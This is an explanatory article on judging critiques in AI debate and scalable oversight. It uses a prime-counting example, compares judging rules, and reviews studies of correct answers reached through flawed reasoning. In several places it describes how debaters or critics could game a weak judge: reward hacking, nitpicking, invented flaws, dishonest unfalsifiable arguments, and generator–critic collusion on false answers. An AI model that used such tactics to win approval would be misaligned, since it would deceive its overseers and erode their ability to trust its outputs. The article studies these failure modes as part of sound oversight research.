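# Judging critiques of AI outputs in debate and critique-based oversight

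## The problem of the real but non-decisive flaw

Debate and critique protocols are methods for supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot reliably check alone. One system, the generator, answers a question and argues for its answer. Another, the critic, looks for flaws in the generator's work. A judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, reads the exchange and gives a verdict. When developers use the protocol for training, the verdict also sets the rewards, so both systems learn to do more of whatever wins. Work on such methods is called scalable oversight. Some papers call the generator the proposer, the prover or Alice, and the critic Bob.

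A critic can point out a real flaw that does not make the answer wrong. For example, a long calculation can contain an error that a later error cancels, or a sound conclusion can rest partly on a silly reason. The judge then has to decide how much the flaw should count against the answer, often without being able to tell whether the answer is right.

Developers already train models this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model as both generator and critic on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of solving the task.

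### Why a judge would want a critic

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by debate. They first distinguish tasks by how hard they are for the human supervisor. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper. A person cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when a machine does them well. For still harder tasks, a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even when given an explanation, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the flaw too subtle to notice.

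A critic helps with such tasks because confirming a flaw usually takes far less work than finding it. Someone who would never find the one bad step in a proof of several hundred pages may still be able to check that step once a critic points to it. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described one debater as having a whole tree of supporting claims in mind while the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a leaf that turns out to be sound, the judge has learned something about the entire tree. Barnes added that the transcript is evidence only if the opponent really raises all the relevant criticisms. The critic's reward for each kind of criticism therefore affects how much the judge can infer from its silence.

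In the simplest arrangement, the generator gives an answer x to a question q, the critic replies with one objection y, and the judge applies a test H that is within its abilities. Irving and colleagues write the result as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some answer x passes the judge's test whatever objection y the critic raises. The generator wins if it can find such an x, and the critic wins if it can find a y that makes the answer fail the test. The judge sees only one objection, but if the critic is strong enough to pick the most damaging one, an answer that survives it would have survived the others too.

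The 2018 version of debate makes the exchange longer and more symmetrical. Two agents answer the same question, possibly with the same answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent attacks the other's case as well as defending its own. The suggested instruction to the judge is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. Irving and colleagues hold that if Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of attacking Bali,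 Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Alice would then lose even though Hawaii may well be the best of the three destinations.

The passport exchange is also a small case of recursive critique, in which objections are themselves open to objection. Alice raises the passport as an objection to Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service is available. Irving and colleagues treat debate as the natural limit of this hierarchy. Nobody could read the full tree of points and counterpoints, so the two agents follow a single branch, and the judge takes its outcome as evidence about the rest. Suppose the judge's test, H, runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that it stays fast as questions grow. Alone, the judge can settle only questions that are easy to compute. In theory, a debate with perfect players and enough turns lets the same judge settle any question in PSPACE,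 the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question. The theorem assumes a suitably chosen H, however. With a human judge, H depends on the instructions and the person's habits, including how much weight they tend to give a harmless mistake.

The whole proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues present as empirical. Their only experiment was a toy one in which an honest agent and a lying agent revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see nothing else. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to name its false digit in advance. The agents could not lie about a pixel, so the game included nothing like a false accusation. The claim about lies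 also doesn't cover the difficult case here, a true objection to a right answer.

### Five flaws in a count of primes

One example is the question "How many primes are there up to 20?" The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, so the answer is 8. The example is useful because anyone can check it by hand. It represents problems where the judge could verify any single step but not redo the whole count.

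| Case | The generator's argument | Its answer | The critic's report | Count after correcting only that | Kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Lists the eight primes and also 9 | 9 | 9 is not prime | 8 | Decisive |
| (b) | Lists the eight primes, leaving out 9 "because 9 is even" | 8 | 9 is not even | 8 | Repairable |
| (c) | Includes 9 and omits 13 | 8 | 9 is not prime | 7 | Argument-breaking |
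| (d) | Leaves out 9 "because 9 is even" and omits 19 | 7 | 9 is not even | 7 | Non-decisive, with a wrong answer |
| (e) | Lists the eight primes | 8 | 17 is not prime | 7 | Invented |

A decisive flaw is a real flaw that makes the answer wrong. In case (a), the extra 9 makes the total too high, and removing it gives the right total. Debate's designers mostly have this kind of case in mind, and the only difficulty is getting the judge to see that 9 is 3 times 3.

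A non-decisive flaw is a real flaw that does not make the answer wrong; either the answer is right, or it is wrong for another reason. In case (b), the generator was correct to leave out 9 but gave a false reason. Replacing "because 9 is even" with "because 9 is 3 times 3" repairs the flaw, and the argument still supports the same answer.

Case (c) is more troublesome. The generator counted a number that is not prime and missed one that is, and because the two errors cancel, the answer is right. Such a flaw is argument-breaking, meaning that the argument gives no good reason to believe the answer, even though the answer may be true.

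In case (d) the critic makes the same remark as in case (b), that 9 is not even, and the flaw is just as easy to repair, since the generator's corrected list still yields 7. But here 7 is wrong, because the list is missing 19 and nobody has mentioned it. A judge who dismisses the remark as pedantic and accepts the answer has accepted a wrong answer, which is a false acceptance. A judge who rejects the answer because of the remark reaches the right verdict for a bad reason, and if rewards follow the verdict, the critic gets full reward even though it missed the error that made the answer wrong.

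An invented flaw, as in case (e), is one that the critic reports but that does not exist. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that earlier work found both that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code and that critics can hallucinate problems. A judge who believes the claim about 17 commits a false rejection, turning down a right answer. This is unlikely with a number as small as 17, but much more likely in the situation Barnes described to Filan, where a listener who knows no physics hears two physicists each claim that the other has made a mistake and cannot tell which claim to pursue.

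In cases (a) and (c), the critic makes the same criticism, "9 is not prime", which is true and equally easy to confirm in both. It is decisive in case (a), where 9 is surplus, but not in case (c), where 9 makes up for the missing 13. A judge who follows the natural policy of fixing the reported error and updating the answer correctly changes the answer from 9 to 8 in case (a). In case (c), the same policy changes the correct answer, 8, to 7.

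So whether a flaw is decisive also depends on the rest of the argument, which the critic may not have addressed. To separate the two cases, the judge has to check the figure of 13, which in practice means recounting. Kenton and colleagues raise this as a limitation of their own set-up, in which the judge rules on the final answer. A judge who has spotted a flaw can no longer trust the generator's answer and may have to derive the right one independently. That is much harder than confirming a local error, so the judge loses part of the advantage that the critic was supposed to provide.

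Case (c) also causes trouble in the 2018 paper's own prime-counting debate. Alice states how many primes there are up to some limit and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. Bob picks the half where he says her count is wrong, and they keep halving until a single number is left for the judge to test. If Alice tells the truth, Bob has no winning reply. But suppose she defends the list in case (c). She claims 8 primes up to 20, with 5 in the lower half (including 9) and 3 in the upper half (omitting 13). Bob picks the lower half, the halving ends at 9, the judge finds that 9 is not prime, and Bob wins even though Alice's total is right. This never happens with perfect players, because a perfect Alice would not have put 9 on her list, but systems in training are not perfect players.

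### The dilemma

If the judge rewards the critic for every real flaw, the critic wins in cases (b) and (c), even though the answer is right in both. The problem gets worse as arguments get longer. If each step of a 200-step argument has an independent 1% chance of containing a harmless slip, the chance that the argument contains at least one is about 87%, so a critic that can find such slips will defeat most right answers of that length. Training also pushes the critic towards the flaws that are easiest to find, which are seldom the deep ones. It learns to nitpick, as the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues did over the wording of problems, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. The generator, in turn, has a reason to write less and commit to less, since the critic can attack every extra sentence.

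Suppose instead that the judge ignores any flaw that does not change the answer. The generator in case (c) then gets the same reward for a list with two errors as for a correct list, so training no longer favours the correct one. A generator that gets no extra reward for sound steps has no reason to keep producing them. The argument is most of what a weak judge has to go on, and the judge can then no longer rely on it to assess the answer.

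Rewarding only decisive flaws also discourages honest checking. A critic that reports "this step is wrong, and I cannot tell whether the answer survives" has told the judge something true and useful, but it gets no reward unless the answer happens to be wrong. It does better to present every flaw as fatal. The rule is also circular, because the judge has to know which flaws are decisive to apply it, and that requires knowing a good deal about whether the answer is right, which is what the judge wanted help with.

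Two suggestions in the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues favour the critic. They say that pointing out a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments should be enough, even if the opponent gave several, because otherwise a short debate could not stand in for a large tree of arguments. They also want the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the other player exposes, even if the game then fails to answer the original question. A third suggestion gives the criticised debater some protection. For arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, they would have debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if the debater overstated it. They do not say how to weigh these considerations against each other, and they concede that the behaviour of imperfect players depends critically on how much the judge values hearing a better argument compared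 with having flaws pointed out.

Irving and colleagues considered dropping the contest and rewarding both systems whenever both are honest, but thought this would make matters worse. Nobody has a prior definition of honesty to put into the reward, so the two systems could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. In the prime example, a generator that leaves out 19 and a critic that agrees the answer is 7 would both be rewarded.

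## Choosing what the judge is asked to decide

How much a harmless flaw costs the generator depends first on the question the judge has to answer. Researchers have proposed or tried at least four:

- Is the generator's final answer right? (final-answer rule)
- Who was the first to say something false? That debater loses. (first-falsehood rule)
- Which statements are still standing at the end? A statement stands if nobody refutes it, and a refuted statement falls unless someone refutes the refutation. (unrefuted-statement rule)
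- Is the generator's claim more accurate and helpful with the critic's objection added than on its own? (added-objection rule)

The table shows the winner under each rule in the prime-counting cases, where the correct count is 8. These results hold if the judge confirms the flaw the critic reports, nobody speaks after the critic, and the added objection is about the total.

| Case | Generator's answer | Final-answer rule | First-falsehood rule | Unrefuted-statement rule | Added-objection rule |
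|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Counts 9 as prime | 9 | Critic | Critic | Critic | Critic |
| (b) Leaves out 9 "because 9 is even" | 8 | Generator | Critic | Generator | Generator |
| (c) Counts 9 and omits 13 | 8 | Generator | Critic | Critic | Generator |
| (d) Leaves out 9 "because 9 is even" and omits 19 | 7 | Critic | Critic | Generator | Generator |

The final-answer and added-objection columns also assume that the judge knows the count is 8. A judge who only corrects the reported error and recalculates gets (c) and (d) wrong, so under the final-answer rule their verdicts match the unrefuted-statement column in all four cases. Only the first-falsehood rule can be applied here without working out a total, but a judge who follows it rejects two correct answers.

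### Voting for the answer that seems right

The alignment researcher Abram Demski argued in *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020) that the final-answer rule gives poor guidance to debaters who are still learning. Most people would start with that rule because the user wants a right answer. Demski wanted an instruction that makes truthful play an equilibrium, meaning that neither debater gains by departing from it. The instruction also has to give useful rewards before the debaters reach that equilibrium, and a human judge has to be able to follow it whether the debaters are bad or good.

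His example is a debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, with a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. The debaters should learn to give subtotals and keep halving the disputed part, as in the prime-counting debate, until one pair is left for the judge to add.

If the judge votes for the answer that seems more likely to be right, a debater gains nothing by offering subtotals early in training, because neither debater's subtotals can be trusted. A debater also gains little by exposing a false statement, because the opponent may have got a step wrong but still reached the right total, and the debater who exposed it may be no more reliable. Demski compared this to high-school debate, where judges who voted by their own opinion on a familiar issue would usually fail to reward good arguments.

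Late in training, the problem is instead how much the judge trusts the debaters. A judge who trusts the debater who answers first will believe its answer regardless of the other's objections, and may dismiss an exposed error as a slip that doesn't affect the result. A judge who trusts neither debater has only unverified subtotals and a few sums of two numbers, which aren't enough to determine the total. Demski conceded that a moderately trusting judge might do better, but he wanted to see the argument for it.

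Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the judge should vote honestly anyway, and that the debaters could get early guidance elsewhere, such as by first training on human debates. She also suggested that the judge state a probability for each answer, p1 and p2, and that the debaters receive rewards of p1 − p2 and p2 − p1. A harmless slip would then lower the generator's reward only as much as it lowered the judge's confidence.

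Kosoy meant yes-or-no questions with a fixed side for each debater, and Demski agreed that his worries about honest voting are much smaller in that setting. Fixed sides don't solve the problem of harmless flaws, though. If the question is whether there are exactly 8 primes up to 20, the debater assigned "no" is wrong and can do little except point out the other side's slips.

Kenton and colleagues used the final-answer rule in their training runs and told the critic to look for one error that would change the outcome, leaving out minor issues. In principle, then, the critic has no flaw to report in cases (b) and (c).

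Once the critic has pointed out a real flaw, though, the judge may have to work out the answer independently, as in case (c). Kenton and colleagues note that the critic may have to do the same, because it cannot know that an error changes the outcome without knowing the right outcome.

A weak judge's performance depends on how well it can solve the problem alone. When Kenton and colleagues ran their judge model as a solver, it answered 66.7% of the validation problems correctly. If it did no better when re-solving a problem after a critic had exposed a flaw, it would get a wrong result about one time in three, and would then probably reject a right answer. This estimate is rough. The judge can reuse the sound steps in the generator's argument, which should reduce its errors, but generators probably slip more often on problems that are also hard for the judge, which would increase them.

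The judge's instructions in that experiment also make one exception to the final-answer rule. The judge must call a solution incorrect if the generator relies on an advanced theorem or a published solution without proving it. Kenton and colleagues warned the judge that the generator might cite results that do not exist, and the judge had no way to look anything up, so the exception seems reasonable. But it lets a critic defeat a right answer by pointing to an unproved citation, and it leaves the judge to decide which results count as advanced.

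Another variant asks the judge two questions. In one set of instructions from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge decides whether a computer program is correct and, separately, whether the critic's stance on it is correct. If the program is correct, both can win when the critic agrees, but the critic loses when it disagrees. If the program is wrong and the critic misses the problem, both can lose. When an answer is right but has a flaw, the critic could therefore report the flaw, say the answer is right, and still win.

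The same instructions limit both sides to arguing about whether the program gives correct output, not about its running time or memory use. They also bar the critic from penalising a reasonable reading of a point that the problem leaves open. These rules exclude a large class of true but irrelevant objections before the exchange starts. They don't help much with case (d), where the critic is right that 7 is wrong but gives a bad reason, that 9 is not even. The judge would have to know about the missing 19 to deny that critic the win.

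### Penalising the first falsehood

Demski next looked for a rule that reliably punishes false statements. He proposed that the first AI to say something the judge thinks is false loses, an idea suggested by the vacation example of Irving and colleagues, in which Alice loses for switching to Hawaii. The opponent may offer arguments to help the judge see the falsehood, but the judge must find them convincing on their merits. If neither debater says anything false, the judge votes according to their honest belief. Demski liked the rule at first because he expected each debater to learn to stay honest for longer and longer.

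The rule is hard on an honest but fallible generator. At the 1% error rate per step assumed earlier, even a 100-step argument is flawless only about 37% of the time (0.99^100), so the generator loses the other 63% of the time against a critic that finds every error. To produce a flawless 100-step argument nine times out of ten, it would have to cut its error rate to about 0.1% per step.

It could get the same result more easily by writing 10 steps instead of 100. The rule also favours whichever side makes fewer claims. A critic that makes one claim with a 5% chance of being false is far less likely to say something false than a generator that makes 100 claims, each with a 1% chance of being false.

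The first-falsehood rule is safe when an honest debater can always argue without error. In *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI's debate research in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had the judge assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never lies or misleads. Under this assumption, if the judge finds compelling evidence that one debater has lied, the other must be the honest one. The judge can then decide the debate without the much harder job of weighing the two cases as wholes.

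Barnes and colleagues knew that the assumption could be false, but argued that this need not matter. If the judge prefers a perfectly honest debater to a dishonest opponent more than half the time, whatever strategy the opponent uses, then honesty is the best strategy. How the judge treats two dishonest debaters makes no difference, since neither would be playing optimally.

That argument works only if the honest debater never makes a mistake, because a judge often cannot tell a mistake from a lie. A generator that writes 100 steps with a 1% error rate does not meet this standard. Barnes and colleagues also worried that if the judge reliably rewards only complete honesty during training, a debater that becomes somewhat less dishonest may get no better results, and so may never learn the honest strategy.

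A commenter on the OpenAI writeup thought this was too pessimistic. If both debaters make false statements, the one who makes them more often will usually make one first, so training should still push both towards making fewer. Arithmetic supports this: if two debaters take turns until one says something false, and the first errs 1% of the time and the second 2%, the second loses about two debates in three. But this rewards the more careful debater, who may not be the one with the right answer. The commenter added that a lot depends on how much judges reward "being a correct stickler on irrelevant points", since a debater who is losing will start arguing that the point is irrelevant. The judge then has to decide whether the flaw matters, which the first-falsehood rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

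Demski gave up on the rule for a different reason. Nothing in it makes a debater support its answer. In a mock debate he wrote, the first AI says that a list adds up to 92 and declines to give any evidence. The second answers 91 and gives subtotals of 50 and 41 for the two halves. The first calls it a liar but won't say which subtotal is wrong. The judge doesn't have time to add up the whole list, and so falls back on the presumption that the first to answer is probably honest, since it could simply pick the true answer. The first AI wins, and the second's subtotals only gave the judge more statements to find false.

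The same is true of the prime-number example. A generator that answers "8" without a list avoids the losses in cases (b) and (c), and one that answers "7" without a list gives the critic no false step to point to.

### Letting unrefuted statements stand

One way to make debaters respond to each other is to count silence against them. According to Demski, high-school debate judges do this. They treat a statement as right if nobody opposes it, and as wrong if someone refutes it, unless the refutation is itself refuted. He called this a terrible rule because it rewards whoever has the last word, and did not examine it further. In case (a), the generator could use a final turn to say that 9 is prime because it is odd. The critic would have no turn left to answer, so the judge would accept both the claim and the total of 9.

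Barnes and colleagues relied on part of this rule. They treated a debater's argument as correct if the other debater could not point to a flaw in it. They saw that a dishonest debater could exploit this by making an argument too large for either side to understand, because an opponent who is sure that something is wrong, but does not know where, cannot point to the flaw.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of both the 2018 proposal and the OpenAI writeup, replied to Demski in the comments with a version that accounts for the time left. If no time remains, the judge makes a best guess. If N + 1 steps remain and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended each of its statements in a further debate of N steps. An unchallenged statement therefore gains some credibility if the opponent had plenty of time to attack it, but a statement made in the final turn is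 judged only on its own plausibility, which removes most of the advantage of speaking last.

Christiano also responded to the mock debate, arguing that a debater who justifies its claims should beat one who neither justifies its own claims nor challenges its opponent's justification. Under this rule, the AI that said 92 would lose unless it picked one of the two subtotals and disputed it.

Christiano conceded that the judge's assumption would be false early in training. Even at the end, the judge knows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He wrote that how much to infer from two answers that both seem defensible is "basically the open research question". Demski remained worried that a dishonest debater could argue in a circle too large for the debate to expose, or give an endless chain of reasons. Christiano replied that when time runs out, the judge should not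 accept "X because Y and Z" unless Y, Z and the inference are all self-evident. A circular argument would then leave the judge unsure about its last link, and therefore about everything that rests on it.

Demski also asked what happens when a debater does challenge a statement. Christiano explained that under OpenAI's rules at the time, a disagreement about Y during a debate about X starts a shorter debate about Y, and the judge decides the whole game on Y alone. In case (c), X is the total and Y is whether 9 is prime, so a generator that defends 9 loses even though its total is right. Christiano mentioned newer rules, not yet published, under which the debaters return to X afterwards and may make new arguments, although a debater who made an untenable claim about X is eventually penalized. Under those rules, a generator in case (c) could give up 9, add the missing 13 and keep its total.

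### Scoring each turn separately

In a later post, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski tried to deal with the problem of the last word by changing how debaters are scored. After each turn, the judge looks only at the new contribution and assumes that nobody will defeat it. A debater earns 1 point for an apparently decisive objection to the previous argument, and nothing for conceding or saying something unconvincing. The debater whose argument is defeated loses 2 points. Scores accumulate, and the debate ends at random or when neither side has more to say.

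In his example, a person finds $100 and asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that does not allow pets, and proposes bringing doughnuts to work instead. The judge finds this convincing, so the second AI gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first then points out that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. The judge agrees again, so the first AI gains 1 point and the second loses 2. The second AI then concedes, and both finish on −1.

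The penalty is larger than the prize so that a beaten debater will concede. Suppose a debater can make a bogus objection that will fool the judge for now, but the opponent is certain to refute it if the debate continues. Let p be the chance that the debate stops first. If a refutation took away 1 point, the objection would earn 1 − (1 − p) = p points on average, which always beats the 0 points for conceding. With a penalty of 2 points, it earns 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half.

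This scheme handles harmless flaws fairly well. In case (b), "9 is not even" doesn't change the total and should earn the critic nothing. In case (c), "9 is not prime" looks decisive, so the generator loses 2 points. But the generator can reply that the list also left out 13 and that the total is still 8. If the judge accepts this, the generator and critic both finish on −1, as in the kitten example. Case (d) is still a problem, because the critic's remark earns nothing and the wrong answer stands.

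Rohin Shah, who later co-authored the paper by Kenton and colleagues, doubted that the new scores helped. He argued that the first debater can open with a lie and go unchallenged. The second debater may know a true objection, but if it expects the first to give a convincing dishonest reply more than half the time, it would lose points on average by objecting, so it concedes.

Shah also argued that the scores are not the source of the problem. If every argument, honest or not, has a rebuttal that convinces the judge, the game does not distinguish honesty from dishonesty, so no scoring rule based on the judge's opinion can make honesty the only equilibrium. If honest arguments instead eventually reach a point that has no convincing rebuttal, and the debate is long enough to get there, the honest debater can end on that point and ordinary win-or-lose scoring is enough. Demski came to agree with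 much of this. In a note he added to *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he conceded that he had given little argument for preferring the new scores. He still thought it enough for dishonest rebuttals to be harder to find during training, even if they always exist.

### Asking whether the objection improves the claim

Barnes and colleagues ask the judge a narrower question. At the start of each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The judge decides whether the claim with the objection is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim on its own. A true objection can still fail this test if it doesn't help anyone who wants to know about the claim.

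Who should win can depend on which claim the objection targets. In case (b), "there are 8 primes up to 20, but 9 is not even" is no better as an answer than "there are 8 primes up to 20", so the generator should win. But if the objection targets the claim "9 is not on the list because it is even", it corrects that claim, and the critic should win. The same holds for the faulty step in each of the other cases, so a critic that can choose the step as its target wins all four. This is a danger in the procedure that Barnes and colleagues built on the question, because the procedure narrows a dispute to one small claim and lets that claim decide the game. The generator can protect itself by conceding an objection and adding it to its argument. This does no harm to its answer in case (b), but in case (c) it would leave the generator with a list of seven primes and an answer of 8.

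Case (d) shows how the question differs from asking whether the answer is right. The final-answer rule can reward the critic for an irrelevant remark. Under the added-objection rule the critic gets no reward, because "there are 7 primes up to 20, but 9 is not even" is no closer to the truth than the claim alone. The critic therefore has a reason to keep looking until it finds the missing 19. But the generator has won with a wrong answer, and the user can conclude from its win only that this objection did not help. To treat the win as evidence for the answer, the user has to assume that the critic would have raised a better objection if there were one.

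A designer could also require the critic to commit to its own answer. In Barnes and colleagues' worked example, the claim is that there are 9 primes up to 20 and the objection is that there are 8, so the judge chooses between two totals. An honest critic in case (b) or (c) would also have to say 8, which would leave nothing to dispute. A critic in case (c) that said 7 would give the generator a chance to mention 13. The drawback is that this protocol cannot use a critic who sees that a step fails but does not know the right answer, such as a referee who finds a gap in a proof without knowing whether the theorem is true.

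## What a real flaw says about whether the answer is right

A judge who cannot answer the question alone can still treat a confirmed flaw as evidence about whether the AI's answer is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how often critics find real flaws in wrong answers compared with right ones. If they find them equally often in both, a confirmed flaw is not evidence either way.

### Updating on a confirmed flaw

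Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Let W mean that the answer is wrong, R that it is right, and F that the critic has found a flaw and the judge has confirmed it. Then:

P(W | F) = P(F | W) P(W) / [P(F | W) P(W) + P(F | R) P(R)]

The probability that an answer with a confirmed flaw is wrong equals the share of all answers that are wrong and have a confirmed flaw, divided by the share of all answers that have a confirmed flaw.

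How strongly a real flaw suggests that an answer is wrong depends on how often right answers have flaws too. Suppose that 30% of a generator's answers are wrong, and that the critic finds a real flaw in 90% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the critic would find a real flaw in 270 wrong answers and 280 right ones. Finding a real flaw therefore raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 30% to about 49%, and a judge who rejected every answer with one would reject slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

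Suppose instead that the critic finds flaws in only 5% of right answers. Then 35 right answers and the same 270 wrong ones have a confirmed flaw, so the chance that an answer with a confirmed flaw is wrong rises to about 89%. Statisticians call the ratio P(F | W) / P(F | R) the likelihood ratio. It is 2.25 in the first example and 18 in the second. If it were 1, finding a flaw would be no evidence about whether the answer is right.

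The ratio moves towards 1 as arguments get longer. If a critic found harmless slips in 87% of right answers, as it could with the 200-step arguments described earlier, and a flaw in every wrong answer, a confirmed flaw would raise the chance that the answer is wrong only from 30% to 33%.

### What the critic did not find

The judge can also learn from what the critic left out. A critic trying to win has more reason to report a fatal error than a minor one, so if a strong critic reports only a minor error, the answer may not contain a fatal one.

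Suppose again that 30% of answers are wrong, and that the critic exposes a decisive flaw in 80% of those. In the other 20%, it reports only a repairable flaw. When the answer is right, it always reports a repairable flaw. Out of 1,000 answers, the critic therefore reports only a repairable flaw in 60 wrong ones and 700 right ones. The chance that such an answer is wrong is 60 in 760, or about 8%, down from 30% before the critique. The judge should therefore be more confident in the answer, even though the critic has shown that the argument contains a mistake.

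This result depends on three assumptions:

- The critic searches the whole argument. If it stopped early and exposed a decisive flaw in only 30% of wrong answers, the chance of error would be about 23%.
- It reports the worst flaw it finds. A critic that reported whatever was easiest to confirm could leave a decisive flaw unmentioned, and the judge could infer little from its choice.
- It always reports a repairable flaw when the answer is right. If it did so for only 40% of right answers, but still did so whenever it missed a decisive flaw, the chance of error would be about 18%.

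The judge also has to recognise that the reported flaw can be fixed. The calculation then estimates how often a hidden error remains, such as the missing 19 in case (d) of the prime count.

### How often right answers rest on flawed reasoning

Several research groups have measured how often right answers come with flawed arguments. In an early large count, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems from twelve open models in the Qwen and Llama families. Annotators with doctoral-level training marked the earliest faulty step in each solution, if there was one. A solution stayed in the set only if three annotators out of at most five agreed, which excluded about 30% of solutions.

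The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule to their counts. It assumes that 30% of answers are wrong, that every wrong answer has a flaw, and that the critic finds every flaw.

| Problem set | Right answers with a faulty step | Chance of error after a confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 92% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 70% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 32.2% | 57% |
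| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% | 45% |

A confirmed flaw is close to conclusive evidence of a wrong answer on grade-school problems, but weak evidence on the hardest set. The 30% error rate is an assumption, because Zheng and colleagues deliberately sampled right and wrong answers in equal numbers, so their data don't show how often models are wrong. Models get more of the hard problems wrong, which would raise the lower figures. If 60% of Omni-MATH answers were wrong, a confirmed flaw would put the chance of error at 74%.

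Those models are now old, but stronger ones also reach right answers by bad arguments. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models whose training rewarded right final answers. The models answered 117 of 146 competition problems correctly, but mathematics graduate students judged the argument sound in only 58 of those 117 solutions. None of the 29 wrong answers had a sound argument. A confirmed flaw would therefore have raised the chance that an answer was wrong from 20% to 33%, and a judge who rejected all 88 flawed solutions would have rejected 59 right answers.

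The models answered 13 of the 31 International Mathematical Olympiad problems correctly, but none of their arguments was sound. Finding a flaw in an argument therefore left the chance that its answer was wrong unchanged at 58%.

Newer models did better on hard physics questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 237 solutions, 130 reached the right answer with no error in the reasoning, 24 reached it despite an error, and 83 reached a wrong answer, all with an error in the reasoning. About 16% of right answers therefore had flawed reasoning, and a confirmed flaw would raise the chance that the answer is wrong from 35% to 78%.

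Of the 24 flaws, 22 did little damage to the argument. Eight were in lines of reasoning that the model abandoned or corrected, seven were in side claims, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that left the result unchanged. The other two broke the argument. In one of these, the question was how many values in a certain set lie below 14, and the model wrongly concluded that two of the values were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, so both lie below 14 and the model's count was still right. If a judge could set aside the 22 harmless flaws, 85 flawed solutions would remain, and 83 of those have wrong answers. But Yeadon and colleagues knew which answers were right when they sorted the flaws, and a judge would not know this.

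The 16% is uncertain because the lead author settled the labels for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers. The reviewers could also see the reference answers, which may have led them to overlook subtle errors when the final answer was correct.

The physics and olympiad results also differ partly because the annotators counted different things as flaws. Guo and colleagues counted guessing a general rule from a few examples, whereas the physics annotators did not count unproved but plausible claims. They did count false statements that a model later corrected, which the grading instructions in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) exclude. Those instructions focus on worse failures, such as a model that solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and in the next step gives the correct x = 73.

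The physics experiment also gives some idea of how likely an answer is to be wrong when a critic finds no flaw. Eight models looked for the first false step in each solution without seeing the reference answer. Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged about 83% of the solutions with wrong answers, close to the 80% in the invented example. A solution it passed had roughly a 9% chance of having a wrong answer, down from 35%. Qwen-2.5-72B, an older open model, flagged only about 37% of the solutions with wrong answers, and a solution it passed still had about a 32% chance of having one.

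These figures include flags that name the wrong step. On average, the eight models named the right step in only 26% of the flawed solutions, so a judge who checked the reported step would often find nothing wrong there.

The first false step may also not be the worst. The annotation guide describes a solution that misstates a height in step 2 and makes a separate mistake in step 7 that determines the final answer. The correct label is step 2, the first false step. A judge who heard only about step 2 and assumed it was the worst flaw would be too confident in the answer.

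### Shortcuts that say little about the answer

An argument can also fall short without containing a false statement. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that use guessing, a numerical search or a remembered formula instead of the reasoning a problem is meant to test. They studied eleven models on hard science and mathematics problems, and the share of a model's right answers reached this way ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

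A panel of AI models made these judgments. On 300 solutions that experts had also labelled, the panel caught 61% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it falsely reported. But they chose that sample to contain many shortcuts. If a model takes few shortcuts, false alarms on its many clean solutions could outnumber the missed shortcuts.

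Their results imply that a shortcut can be almost no evidence that an answer is wrong. About 43% of Claude Opus 4.7's shortcut solutions were right, compared with 42% of its other solutions. For GPT-4.1 the figures were about 7% and 14%, so a shortcut did make a wrong answer more likely, although most of that model's answers were wrong with or without one.

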